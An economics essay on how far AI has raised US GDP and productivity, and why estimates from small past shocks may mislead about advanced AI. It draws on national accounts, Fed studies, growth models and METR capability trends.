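Suppose a US company spends 100 million dollars on a data centre, of which 60 million goes on imported chips and servers and 40 million on American builders, engineers and equipment. Investment rises by 100 million and imports by 60 million, so GDP rises by 40 million. Statisticians subtract the 60 million because it is included in investment but was spent on goods made abroad, so the imports themselves do not reduce GDP.

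*Artificial intelligence and the US economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) applies this accounting to the first three quarters of 2025. It finds that spending on AI and other information technology clearly boosted US demand but added less to GDP, because so much of the hardware was imported. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) extends the calculation to the first quarter of 2026, adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers and subtracting net imports of computers and parts. The total made a meaningful contribution to growth over the period, but it varied a lot between quarters because jumps in imports offset much of the investment.

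Both calculations are approximate because the national accounts have no line for AI. The figures for computers, for example, include ordinary office machines. Researchers can extend the pre-2023 trend and count only spending above it as AI, but the trend becomes less reliable each year. Company reports of capital spending, by contrast, leave out some AI investment because the big technology firms increasingly lease data centres instead of building them.

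Even a perfect calculation would not measure the boom's effect on GDP. Suppose an economy with a GDP of 30 trillion dollars grows by 600 billion in a year. Its data-centre investment rises by 300 billion, of which 180 billion is spent on imports.

| Calculation | Amount | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| All the extra investment | 300 billion | 50% |
| Extra investment minus imports | 120 billion | 20% |
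| Effect if builders would otherwise have put up 90 billion of housing and factories | 30 billion | 5% |
| Effect if builders would otherwise have been idle, and their spending adds 60 billion | 180 billion | 30% |

The first two rows are accounting, while the last two are causal effects that depend on what would have happened without the boom. The national accounts do not record that, and they would show the same 120 billion in both cases. To choose between them, a researcher needs an instrument for data-centre spending or evidence from a similar shock, such as the government purchases that Wolf uses.

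Finished data centres also produce services. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that, at current prices and rates of use, these services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. This is plausible only if customers gain at least as much as they pay, because GDP subtracts what a business spends on AI services from that business's own value added. GDP does not subtract wear and tear, which matters more for AI chips than for most buildings because companies replace the chips so often. If a data centre sells services worth 40 million a year while its chips lose 25 million in value, GDP includes the full 40 million, but the country is only 15 million better off.

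### The Federal Reserve staff's assessment

In a staff paper published on 12 November 2026 and based mostly on work completed in June, Carollo and colleagues assess how much AI has affected the US economy.

| Area | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Investment | Spending on data centres and their equipment has risen sharply and will probably rise further |
| Adoption | Growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all |
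| Prices | Memory chips and other inputs cost more, and the effect is large enough to raise headline inflation |
| Jobs | Small and mixed effects, with some evidence for early-career workers and a few narrow occupations |
| Productivity | A small effect so far, though large and lasting gains seem likely later |

So far, this looks more like a demand shock than a supply shock. Software prices have risen too, but Carollo and colleagues think the increase may partly reflect new AI features. When a program costs 10 per cent more because it does more, statisticians should count the increase as extra output. If they count it as inflation, they understate productivity, and an improvement in supply looks like a rise in demand.

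Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup in productivity growth mostly predates the current AI innovations and probably has earlier causes. Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, explains why the timing supports this conclusion. Output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022. The faster growth began a few months before ChatGPT's release, when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy. It also followed a wave of new businesses and job changes during the pandemic recovery, which could have moved workers to more productive firms.

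Official averages support this timing. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity grew by 2.2 per cent a year over the business cycle that began at the end of 2019. If growth also averaged 2.2 per cent after mid-2022, it must have been about as fast in the two and a half years before that, when almost nobody used generative AI. Pandemic closures distorted the figures for those years because low-paid service workers lost their jobs first, which raised average output per hour. But most of that distortion had reversed by mid-2022, so it should have little effect on the average.

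### The case that AI is already raising productivity

AI could be sustaining faster growth that something else started. The effects of pandemic job changes should fade, whereas AI use and investment have grown every year. Syverson accepts that AI may be contributing by now, and thinks it becomes a more plausible cause the longer the speed-up lasts. Early gains could also be larger than the figures show, because of the productivity J-curve.

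One estimate would attribute most of the pickup to AI. A July article in Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the St. Louis Fed put the productivity gain from generative AI at 1.1 per cent between 2022 and late 2024. The article calls this modest compared with total productivity growth of 1.6 per cent in 2023 and 2.3 per cent in 2024, but the extra growth is a better comparison. Growing at 2.2 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent for two years adds about 1.4 per cent to productivity, and a gain of 1.1 per cent would explain nearly four fifths of that. However, an estimate like this depends on how much of the time workers save on tasks becomes extra output, and the studies of software developers suggest that much of it does not.

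The information sector, which includes software publishers and data processing, provides more direct evidence. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual and much faster than productivity in the whole economy. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (February 2026), noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and concluded that AI was making a large contribution. Even a sector with only 5 per cent of national output would add 0.3 percentage points to national productivity growth, nearly half of the pickup, if its own productivity growth rose by 6 points.

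But this sector sells AI as well as using it. A data centre employs few people, so when demand for AI services jumps, the sector's output per hour rises even if its programmers work no faster. Its productivity growth is therefore partly a result of the investment boom.

Comparing all industries avoids relying on a single sector. The Kansas City Fed compared the share of firms using AI in each industry with the industry's productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025. Industries where that share was 10 percentage points higher had annual productivity growth about 2 percentage points faster, and adoption accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in growth between industries.

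That slope is too steep to be entirely an effect of AI. If it were, AI would add 2 points to annual growth in an economy where 10 per cent of firms use it, more than the whole pickup of 1.3 points in the Kansas City Fed's data. (This pickup is larger than Syverson's because the data and dates differ.) Productivity in industries such as information was also growing fast before generative AI, and this comparison does not subtract that earlier growth.

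The Kansas City Fed's second comparison relates AI adoption to the change in each industry's contribution to national productivity growth from the 2010s. Adoption explains only 3 per cent of the variation. For instance, manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although AI use is less common in manufacturing. Syverson made a similar comparison and found a positive link that could easily be due to chance. The link is more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity growth rose sharply despite low adoption. Syverson warns against relying on that result, since dropping an inconvenient industry after seeing the data makes a false finding more likely.

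Soto and colleagues group industries by exposure to AI and find faster productivity growth in the most exposed group, but trends in all the groups have stayed fairly steady. A widening gap between the groups would be better evidence of an AI effect. The industry data are consistent with AI contributing to the pickup, probably in a few sectors, but do not support the view that AI explains most of it.

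### The latest official figures

Productivity in US nonfarm businesses grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.7 per cent, consistent with a favourable supply shock. In manufacturing, however, productivity rose by only 0.3 per cent and unit labour costs rose by 2.7 per cent. Over the year to the third quarter, nonfarm productivity grew by a more ordinary 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

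Figures for single quarters are a poor guide because they vary widely and the bureau often revises them. The table uses the bureau's figures, some taken from reports by The Productivity Institute, Quartz (2026), Truflation (*Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*) and 24/7 Wall St. (*U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts*, 2026).

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
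|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | – | 4.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Q2 2026 | – | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | – |

The revision for the last quarter of 2025 was one percentage point, which is larger than the pickup economists are trying to explain. Alex Imas, whose review of AI and productivity was discussed earlier, wrote in March 2026 that a big upward revision had convinced him AI gains were starting to appear in national data. The bureau's revisions around that time raised productivity because it had overestimated hours worked, while its estimate of output stayed the same. This is consistent with firms producing as much with fewer people, but it does not show that AI was the reason.

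### How many quarters it would take to detect an effect

A *power calculation* shows how much data a researcher needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of quarterly annualised productivity growth, and $\delta$ the rise in average growth that she wants to detect. The average of $n$ quarters has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. To have an 80 per cent chance of a result that is significant at the 5 per cent level, the rise must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance and 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance). Solving for $n$ gives

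$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The six latest figures in the table have a standard deviation of 1.78. The other column uses a more cautious 3 to allow for recessions and other disruptions.

| Rise in annual growth | Quarters needed if $s$ = 3 | Quarters needed if $s$ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 282 | 99 |
| 0.7 points | 144 | 51 |
| 1.5 points | 31 | 11 |

The middle row shows the pickup that Syverson describes. Detecting it would take about 13 years of data if growth stays as steady as in the past six quarters, and 36 years with the more cautious value for volatility. Six quarters are too few to measure volatility well, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.4.

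If AI had raised growth by 0.7 points as soon as ChatGPT came out, a test on the sixteen quarters since then would have had a 35 per cent chance of detecting the rise with the lower standard deviation and 15 per cent with the higher one. Finding no significant change is therefore weak evidence that AI has had no effect. The test would probably have detected a rise of 2 points or more by now.

The formula is optimistic in two respects. It treats the earlier average of 1.5 per cent as known, although researchers have to estimate it too. If they estimate it from the 40 quarters of the 2010s, and volatility was the same then, the estimate is too uncertain for any amount of later data to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.7-point rise. The formula also assumes that the whole effect arrives at once. If the effect builds up steadily from zero to 0.7 points over the sample, the average rise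 is half as large and researchers need four times as many quarters.

The figure of 51 quarters also depends on the assumption that one quarter's growth is unrelated to the next. If strong quarters tend to follow strong ones, with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring quarters, the figure rises to about 94. If measurement errors reverse themselves, so that strong quarters tend to follow weak ones, it could fall to about 27.

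More importantly, the calculation concerns only whether productivity growth has changed, and not whether AI caused the change.

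## From small past shocks to advanced AI

Estimates of what AI has done so far are a guide to much more capable AI only if the future resembles the past in several ways. An economist who scales up past estimates relies on an argument like this:

1. Past AI shocks are the same kind of event as future ones.
2. The economy's response grows in proportion to the size of the shock.
3. The structure of the economy, including how firms and workers make decisions, stays the same.
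4. Past estimates, multiplied by the size of the future shock, therefore predict the effects of advanced AI.

All of this is reasonable for a slightly better chatbot next year, but doubtful for systems that could do most office work or run their own research. For those systems, the estimates could be too high or too low.

### How quickly the technology changes

The US patent data mostly cover planning and knowledge-processing systems, and the Danish data on chatbots end in December 2024. AI has changed a great deal since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the evaluator METR, tracks progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models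 now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

At that pace, the time horizon grows tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two, and a two-year gap between collecting data and publishing a study is not unusual. Over a five-year impulse response, the horizon would double about 17 times. The pace seems well measured, but the horizon estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

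But economic effects need not grow as fast as time horizons. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that 80 per cent time horizons (the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time) extrapolated from test scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Most jobs mix work that a computer can check with work that needs judgement, so a hundredfold longer horizon might change an accountant's day only a little.

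### Sixty-seven typical shocks

In the British patent study, an AI shock of typical size raises TFP by up to 0.15 per cent. If advanced AI raised TFP by 10 per cent, that would be equivalent to a shock about 67 times the typical size (10 ÷ 0.15), far larger than any in the data. The study's instrument covers 102 quarters, and if the shocks follow a bell curve, the largest favourable one would be about 2.5 times the typical size and would raise TFP by about 0.4 per cent.

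Adding up small shocks doesn't solve the problem. Sixty-seven favourable shocks, one each quarter, would take almost 17 years. Long before the end, firms would expect the next one, so it would no longer be a surprise.

A local projection fits a straight line, so it assumes that a shock twice as large has twice the effect. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, show what it estimates when that assumption is wrong. Let $g_h(x)$ be the average outcome $h$ quarters after a shock of size $x$, and $g_h'(x)$ the effect of making that shock slightly larger. The estimate is then

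$$\theta_h = \int \omega(x)\, g_h'(x)\, dx$$

where the weights $\omega(x)$ are never negative and add up to one. A VAR with enough lags estimates the same average. This is reassuring for a study of past shocks, because the result is a genuine average of causal effects even if the true response bends. But the weights depend on the shocks in the data. If these follow a bell curve, so do the weights, and shocks more than three times the typical size get less than 0.3 per cent of the total.

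A nonlinearity too small to detect can therefore make the forecast badly wrong. Suppose the true effect on TFP, in per cent, is $0.15x + 0.0001x^3$. A local projection would estimate a coefficient of 0.1503 instead of 0.15, a difference far smaller than any realistic standard error. Yet a shock of 67 would raise TFP by about 40 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent implied by the linear estimate.

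Linearity is easier to defend in event studies. *Dynamic Local Average Treatment Effects in Time Series* (2025) points out that a short section of a curve is nearly straight, so the assumption is more credible for changes within 30 minutes or a day than for changes over a month or a quarter. That helps a researcher measure how bond yields react to one model release, but it doesn't show the shape of the curve for larger shocks.

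The bend also has an economic meaning. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft from March, model output as the result of many tasks that all have to be done. The *elasticity of substitution* $\sigma$ measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit output. Economists call these tasks *weak links*. If tasks that make up a share $s$ of GDP become $z$ times as productive, output is multiplied by

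$$\left[(1-s) + s\,z^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Jones and Tonetti suppose that cognitive work makes up a third of GDP. The table shows the formula's results for a tiny improvement in that work and for an infinite one.

| Elasticity of substitution | GDP gain if cognitive tasks become 1% more productive | GDP gain if they become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
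| 0.3 | 0.33% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.33% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.33% | 238% |

Small shocks reveal the share $s$ but almost nothing about the elasticity $\sigma$, which mainly determines the effect of a very large shock. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's draft gives a gain of 18 per cent from infinite productivity in cognitive tasks, which make up a third of the economy. This gain is surprisingly small, partly because the calculation leaves all other work unchanged. If the workers and machines freed from cognitive tasks could move to the remaining tasks and be equally productive there, the gain would be about 78 per cent.

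### When the response depends on the state of the economy

Researchers can let the response vary with conditions by adding an interaction term to the local projection:

$$Y_{t+h} = \beta_0^h X_t + \beta_1^h S_{t-1} X_t + \text{error}$$

Here $X_t$ is the shock and $S_{t-1}$ describes the economy just before it. For AI, $S$ could be the share of firms that already use the technology. Suppose the estimated response, in per cent, is $0.05 + 0.5S$, from a sample in which $S$ rose from 0 to 0.2. The response then grew from 0.05 to 0.15 per cent as AI spread, and the equation implies 0.55 per cent once every firm uses it ($S = 1$). But the 0.55 per cent figure is also an extrapolation, because no observation has $S$ above 0.2.

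Within the range of the data, state-dependent local projections are quite robust. Winkler shows that they average over effects that can occur, even if the equation has the wrong form. Conventional state-dependent VARs can give a response outside the range of possible effects, and they usually hold the state fixed. Winkler cites a dispute about whether government spending has larger effects in recessions. A study using such a VAR found that it does, while one using local projections found about the same effect as in normal times. The VAR assumed that a recession would last for years, while the local projections averaged over the usual recoveries.

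That averaging is a limitation for advanced AI. Winkler cites work by Gonçalves and colleagues showing that, when shocks follow a bell curve, state-dependent local projections estimate the effect of a shock too small to change the state, whereas a major advance in AI would change it. Suppose each unit of shock raises TFP by 0.1 per cent while less than half of firms use AI, and by 0.5 per cent once more than half do, because suppliers and customers can then connect their systems. From data with low adoption, a researcher would predict that a shock of 20 raises TFP by 2 per cent. If that shock pushes adoption past one half almost at once, the gain is close to 10 per cent. Gonçalves and colleagues are developing more flexible methods for larger shocks, but these still need some large shocks in the data.

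### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that estimated relationships between economic variables depend on people's expectations and the policies in force, so they can stop holding when either changes. For example, hours worked fell after technology shocks before 1984 but rose after them in later decades.

Advanced AI could change behaviour before anyone uses it. Suppose a firm spends 50,000 dollars training a graduate, who then brings in 10,000 dollars a year more than her salary. If the firm expects to need her for ten years, hiring her is worthwhile. If it expects AI to do the job in four, it would lose 10,000 dollars by hiring her, so it doesn't. Data from years when nobody expected such systems don't show this response.

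Extrapolating from small shocks can also fail when AI goes from assisting workers to replacing them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine does it more cheaply than a person. Suppose a report costs 10 dollars when an employee writes it and 12 dollars when AI does. If the price of AI falls by 10 per cent, to 10.80 dollars, the firm still uses the employee. After another 10 per cent fall, to 9.72 dollars, it switches entirely to AI. An economist who had studied only the first price cut would wrongly predict that the second would have no effect.

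The switch hardly raises productivity when it happens, because the two costs are almost equal. In the model, the gain comes afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This estimate is fragile because they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half the reported rate, the minimum gap is only 0.1 points. A study of the first year after a switch could therefore find job losses and almost no productivity gain, and both findings would be a poor guide to the following decade.

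Structural change can also reduce the benefits of AI. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and shrink the consumer market, which could leave too little reward for further AI innovation. Past data cannot show this effect because AI has never been large enough to cause it.

### When AI does the research

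Automated research could turn a level effect into a growth effect. Let $A$ be the stock of useful ideas and $R$ the amount of research effort. Jones and Tonetti use a standard equation for how research adds to ideas, in which

$$\dot{A} = q\,R\,A^{-2}$$

The left side is the number of new ideas per year, and $q$ is a constant. The exponent of −2 means that each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of ideas, $qR/A^3$. If a country doubles its research effort once, growth doubles at first, then falls back to its old rate as new ideas become harder to find. The level of $A$ stays permanently higher than it would have been without the doubling.

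Now suppose that better ideas also increase research effort, because they include AI systems that do research. Let $R = N A^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of human researchers and $\alpha$ is the percentage rise in effective research effort from 1 per cent more ideas. The growth rate becomes

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = q\,N\,A^{\alpha-3}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the old equation. When $\alpha$ is 3, the two effects of past discoveries cancel out, and any increase in $N$ raises growth permanently. Above 3, growth keeps accelerating even if the number of researchers never changes. The table shows how much doubling $N$ once raises the stock of ideas if growth starts at 1 per cent a year.

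| Feedback from ideas to research ($\alpha$) | Gain after 3 years | Gain after 30 years | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 17% | 26% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 20% | 41% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 26% | 100% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 35% | No limit |

The first three years hardly differ. Also, a response estimated from the patents of recent decades reflects a period when people did nearly all the research, so even a perfect estimate would contain the old $\alpha$.

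Some evidence suggests that the feedback is now getting stronger inside AI companies. METR examined one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check these estimates properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

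A doubling also does not show that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into steps: better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI. He argues that a doubling without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest bottleneck theories he has seen economists endorse. But computing power could become a limit later. Faster AI research speeds up research in other fields only as far as laboratories, clinical trials and regulators allow, so $\alpha$ may be high for AI and low for medicine.

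Jones and Tonetti's simulations show that past data do little to narrow the range of possible future growth rates. If machines keep improving relative to people at the pace seen across private business, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy follows the much faster pace of the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Jones and Tonetti also vary the share of tasks that machines can never do, which past data cannot determine. In the private-business version, fitted to the same past data each time, growth eventually explodes if machines can do everything, but falls towards 0.5 per cent a year if people must always do 3 per cent of tasks.

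### Electrification and computers

Earlier general-purpose technologies are better precedents for the size of advanced AI's effects than any quarterly shock. They also suggest long delays before large gains appear. Electricity produced large gains in factories only about forty years after the first power stations opened. The first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but US output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year until the mid-1990s. It then grew by nearly 3 per cent a year for about a decade before slowing again.

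Neither technology permanently raised the growth rate. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because she still has to decide what to calculate.

These technologies can have had large effects even though growth stayed steady. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of their TFP growth up to 2023, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated. Growth might have faded without each new wave of technology. If so, AI could be enormously valuable even if it only kept growth at 2 per cent.

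The precedents are weaker evidence about AI that can do research or replace people in most tasks. Jones suggests that automating intelligence may have broader effects than electricity or semiconductors. The delays might also be shorter, since much of the lag came from redesigning factories and procedures, and capable AI could do some of that work. Two technologies are also a very small sample. They are poor grounds for predicting that advanced AI will take forty years to show up in productivity, though they do give good reason to doubt that a major invention must do so within three years.

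### Is current AI worth studying?

Joel Becker, a former economist who now studies AI progress, argues in *Economists, mobilize* that applied micro studies of "yesterday's AI" are not the most important work. Becker agrees with a colleague that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of exceeding people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, and compares talking to economists about AI with returning to Britain in protective gear in March 2020, when relatives laughed at the excessive caution. For Becker, the important questions are when AI will sharply speed up AI research, how soon something like superintelligence might follow, and how governments should respond. Becker thinks AI's spread and its effects on jobs matter mainly where they affect what the leading AI companies can produce.

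AI is progressing so quickly that a precise estimate of how a 2024 chatbot affected wages will be of little use to a government preparing for systems that can replace whole teams. Small effects so far could also be falsely reassuring, because worker replacement and automated research may have large effects only once AI passes certain capability thresholds.

Economists who study current AI can answer that any forecast needs numerical inputs. For example, the tenfold gap between the two 2024 TFP forecasts comes mostly from assumptions that adoption data can help settle. Studies of firms also reveal bottlenecks that capability tests miss, such as the need for colleagues to review AI-written code. If young people are losing entry-level work, payroll records can show it years before any effect is visible in national productivity figures.

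Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, add that an explosion in AI capabilities, which they accept is already happening, is not enough for double-digit growth. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline for annual growth over the next 10 to 15 years. Growth of 4.7 per cent would double income in 15 years. Double-digit growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on what AI automates, enough buyers and investment, no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain, and automated research that makes technology itself grow explosively. Several of these conditions concern spending and investment, which economists can start measuring now.

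Becker also asks for randomised trials of AI on technical work, repeated surveys of workers' productivity and better growth models, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Becker is right that another estimate of an old model's average effect has little long-term value. But how fast firms reorganise, how easily one task substitutes for another and how much AI speeds up research will still matter when today's models are obsolete. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), lists innovation and transition dynamics among its nine challenges, and studies of current AI can contribute to both.

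### Designs that would carry further

Economists could test extrapolation directly by predicting the effect of each new generation of models before its release. They would publish in advance the outcome to be measured, the comparison group, the time window and the predicted response, along with a forecast of the model's abilities so that they could calculate the capability surprise. Companies would then give the new model to randomly chosen teams first. Registering the time window would also remove a problem in the bond-yield studies, whose results depend on how many days the researchers include.

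Suppose three successive generations of AI models each double the time horizon, and raise a support team's output by 4, 8 and 12 per cent compared with no AI. Linear extrapolation gives 16 per cent for the fourth. If the actual gain is 13 per cent, a new bottleneck may be appearing. If it is 30 per cent, the model may have begun to replace part of the team's work instead of only assisting with it. A method that is badly wrong one generation ahead should not be trusted for ten, and a record of these errors would show how quickly extrapolation becomes unreliable.

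The same experiment in research teams could help to estimate $\alpha$. Researchers would measure how much useful research a team completes with each generation, counting the time the team spends waiting for computing power or laboratory results. Inside AI companies, this would work best if outside evaluators agreed in advance which results the company could not redact.

Estimates from past shocks can also supply the parameters of a structural model, which can then be used to calculate the response to a larger shock. The elasticity $\sigma$ is a good candidate, because its value noticeably changes how a moderate shock affects the composition of spending, even though it barely changes the effect on GDP. Suppose AI doubles productivity in tasks that make up a third of spending, and workers are free to move between tasks. Those tasks' share of spending falls to 24 per cent if $\sigma$ is 0.3,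 but only to 30 per cent if it is 0.75. Firms' accounts could show such a difference within a few years, provided that researchers can separate it from other changes in what firms buy. Estimating $\sigma$ this way would narrow the range for infinitely productive cognitive work, which is 19 to 238 per cent of GDP in the earlier table, although $\sigma$ could still change once AI takes over tasks that no machine has done before.
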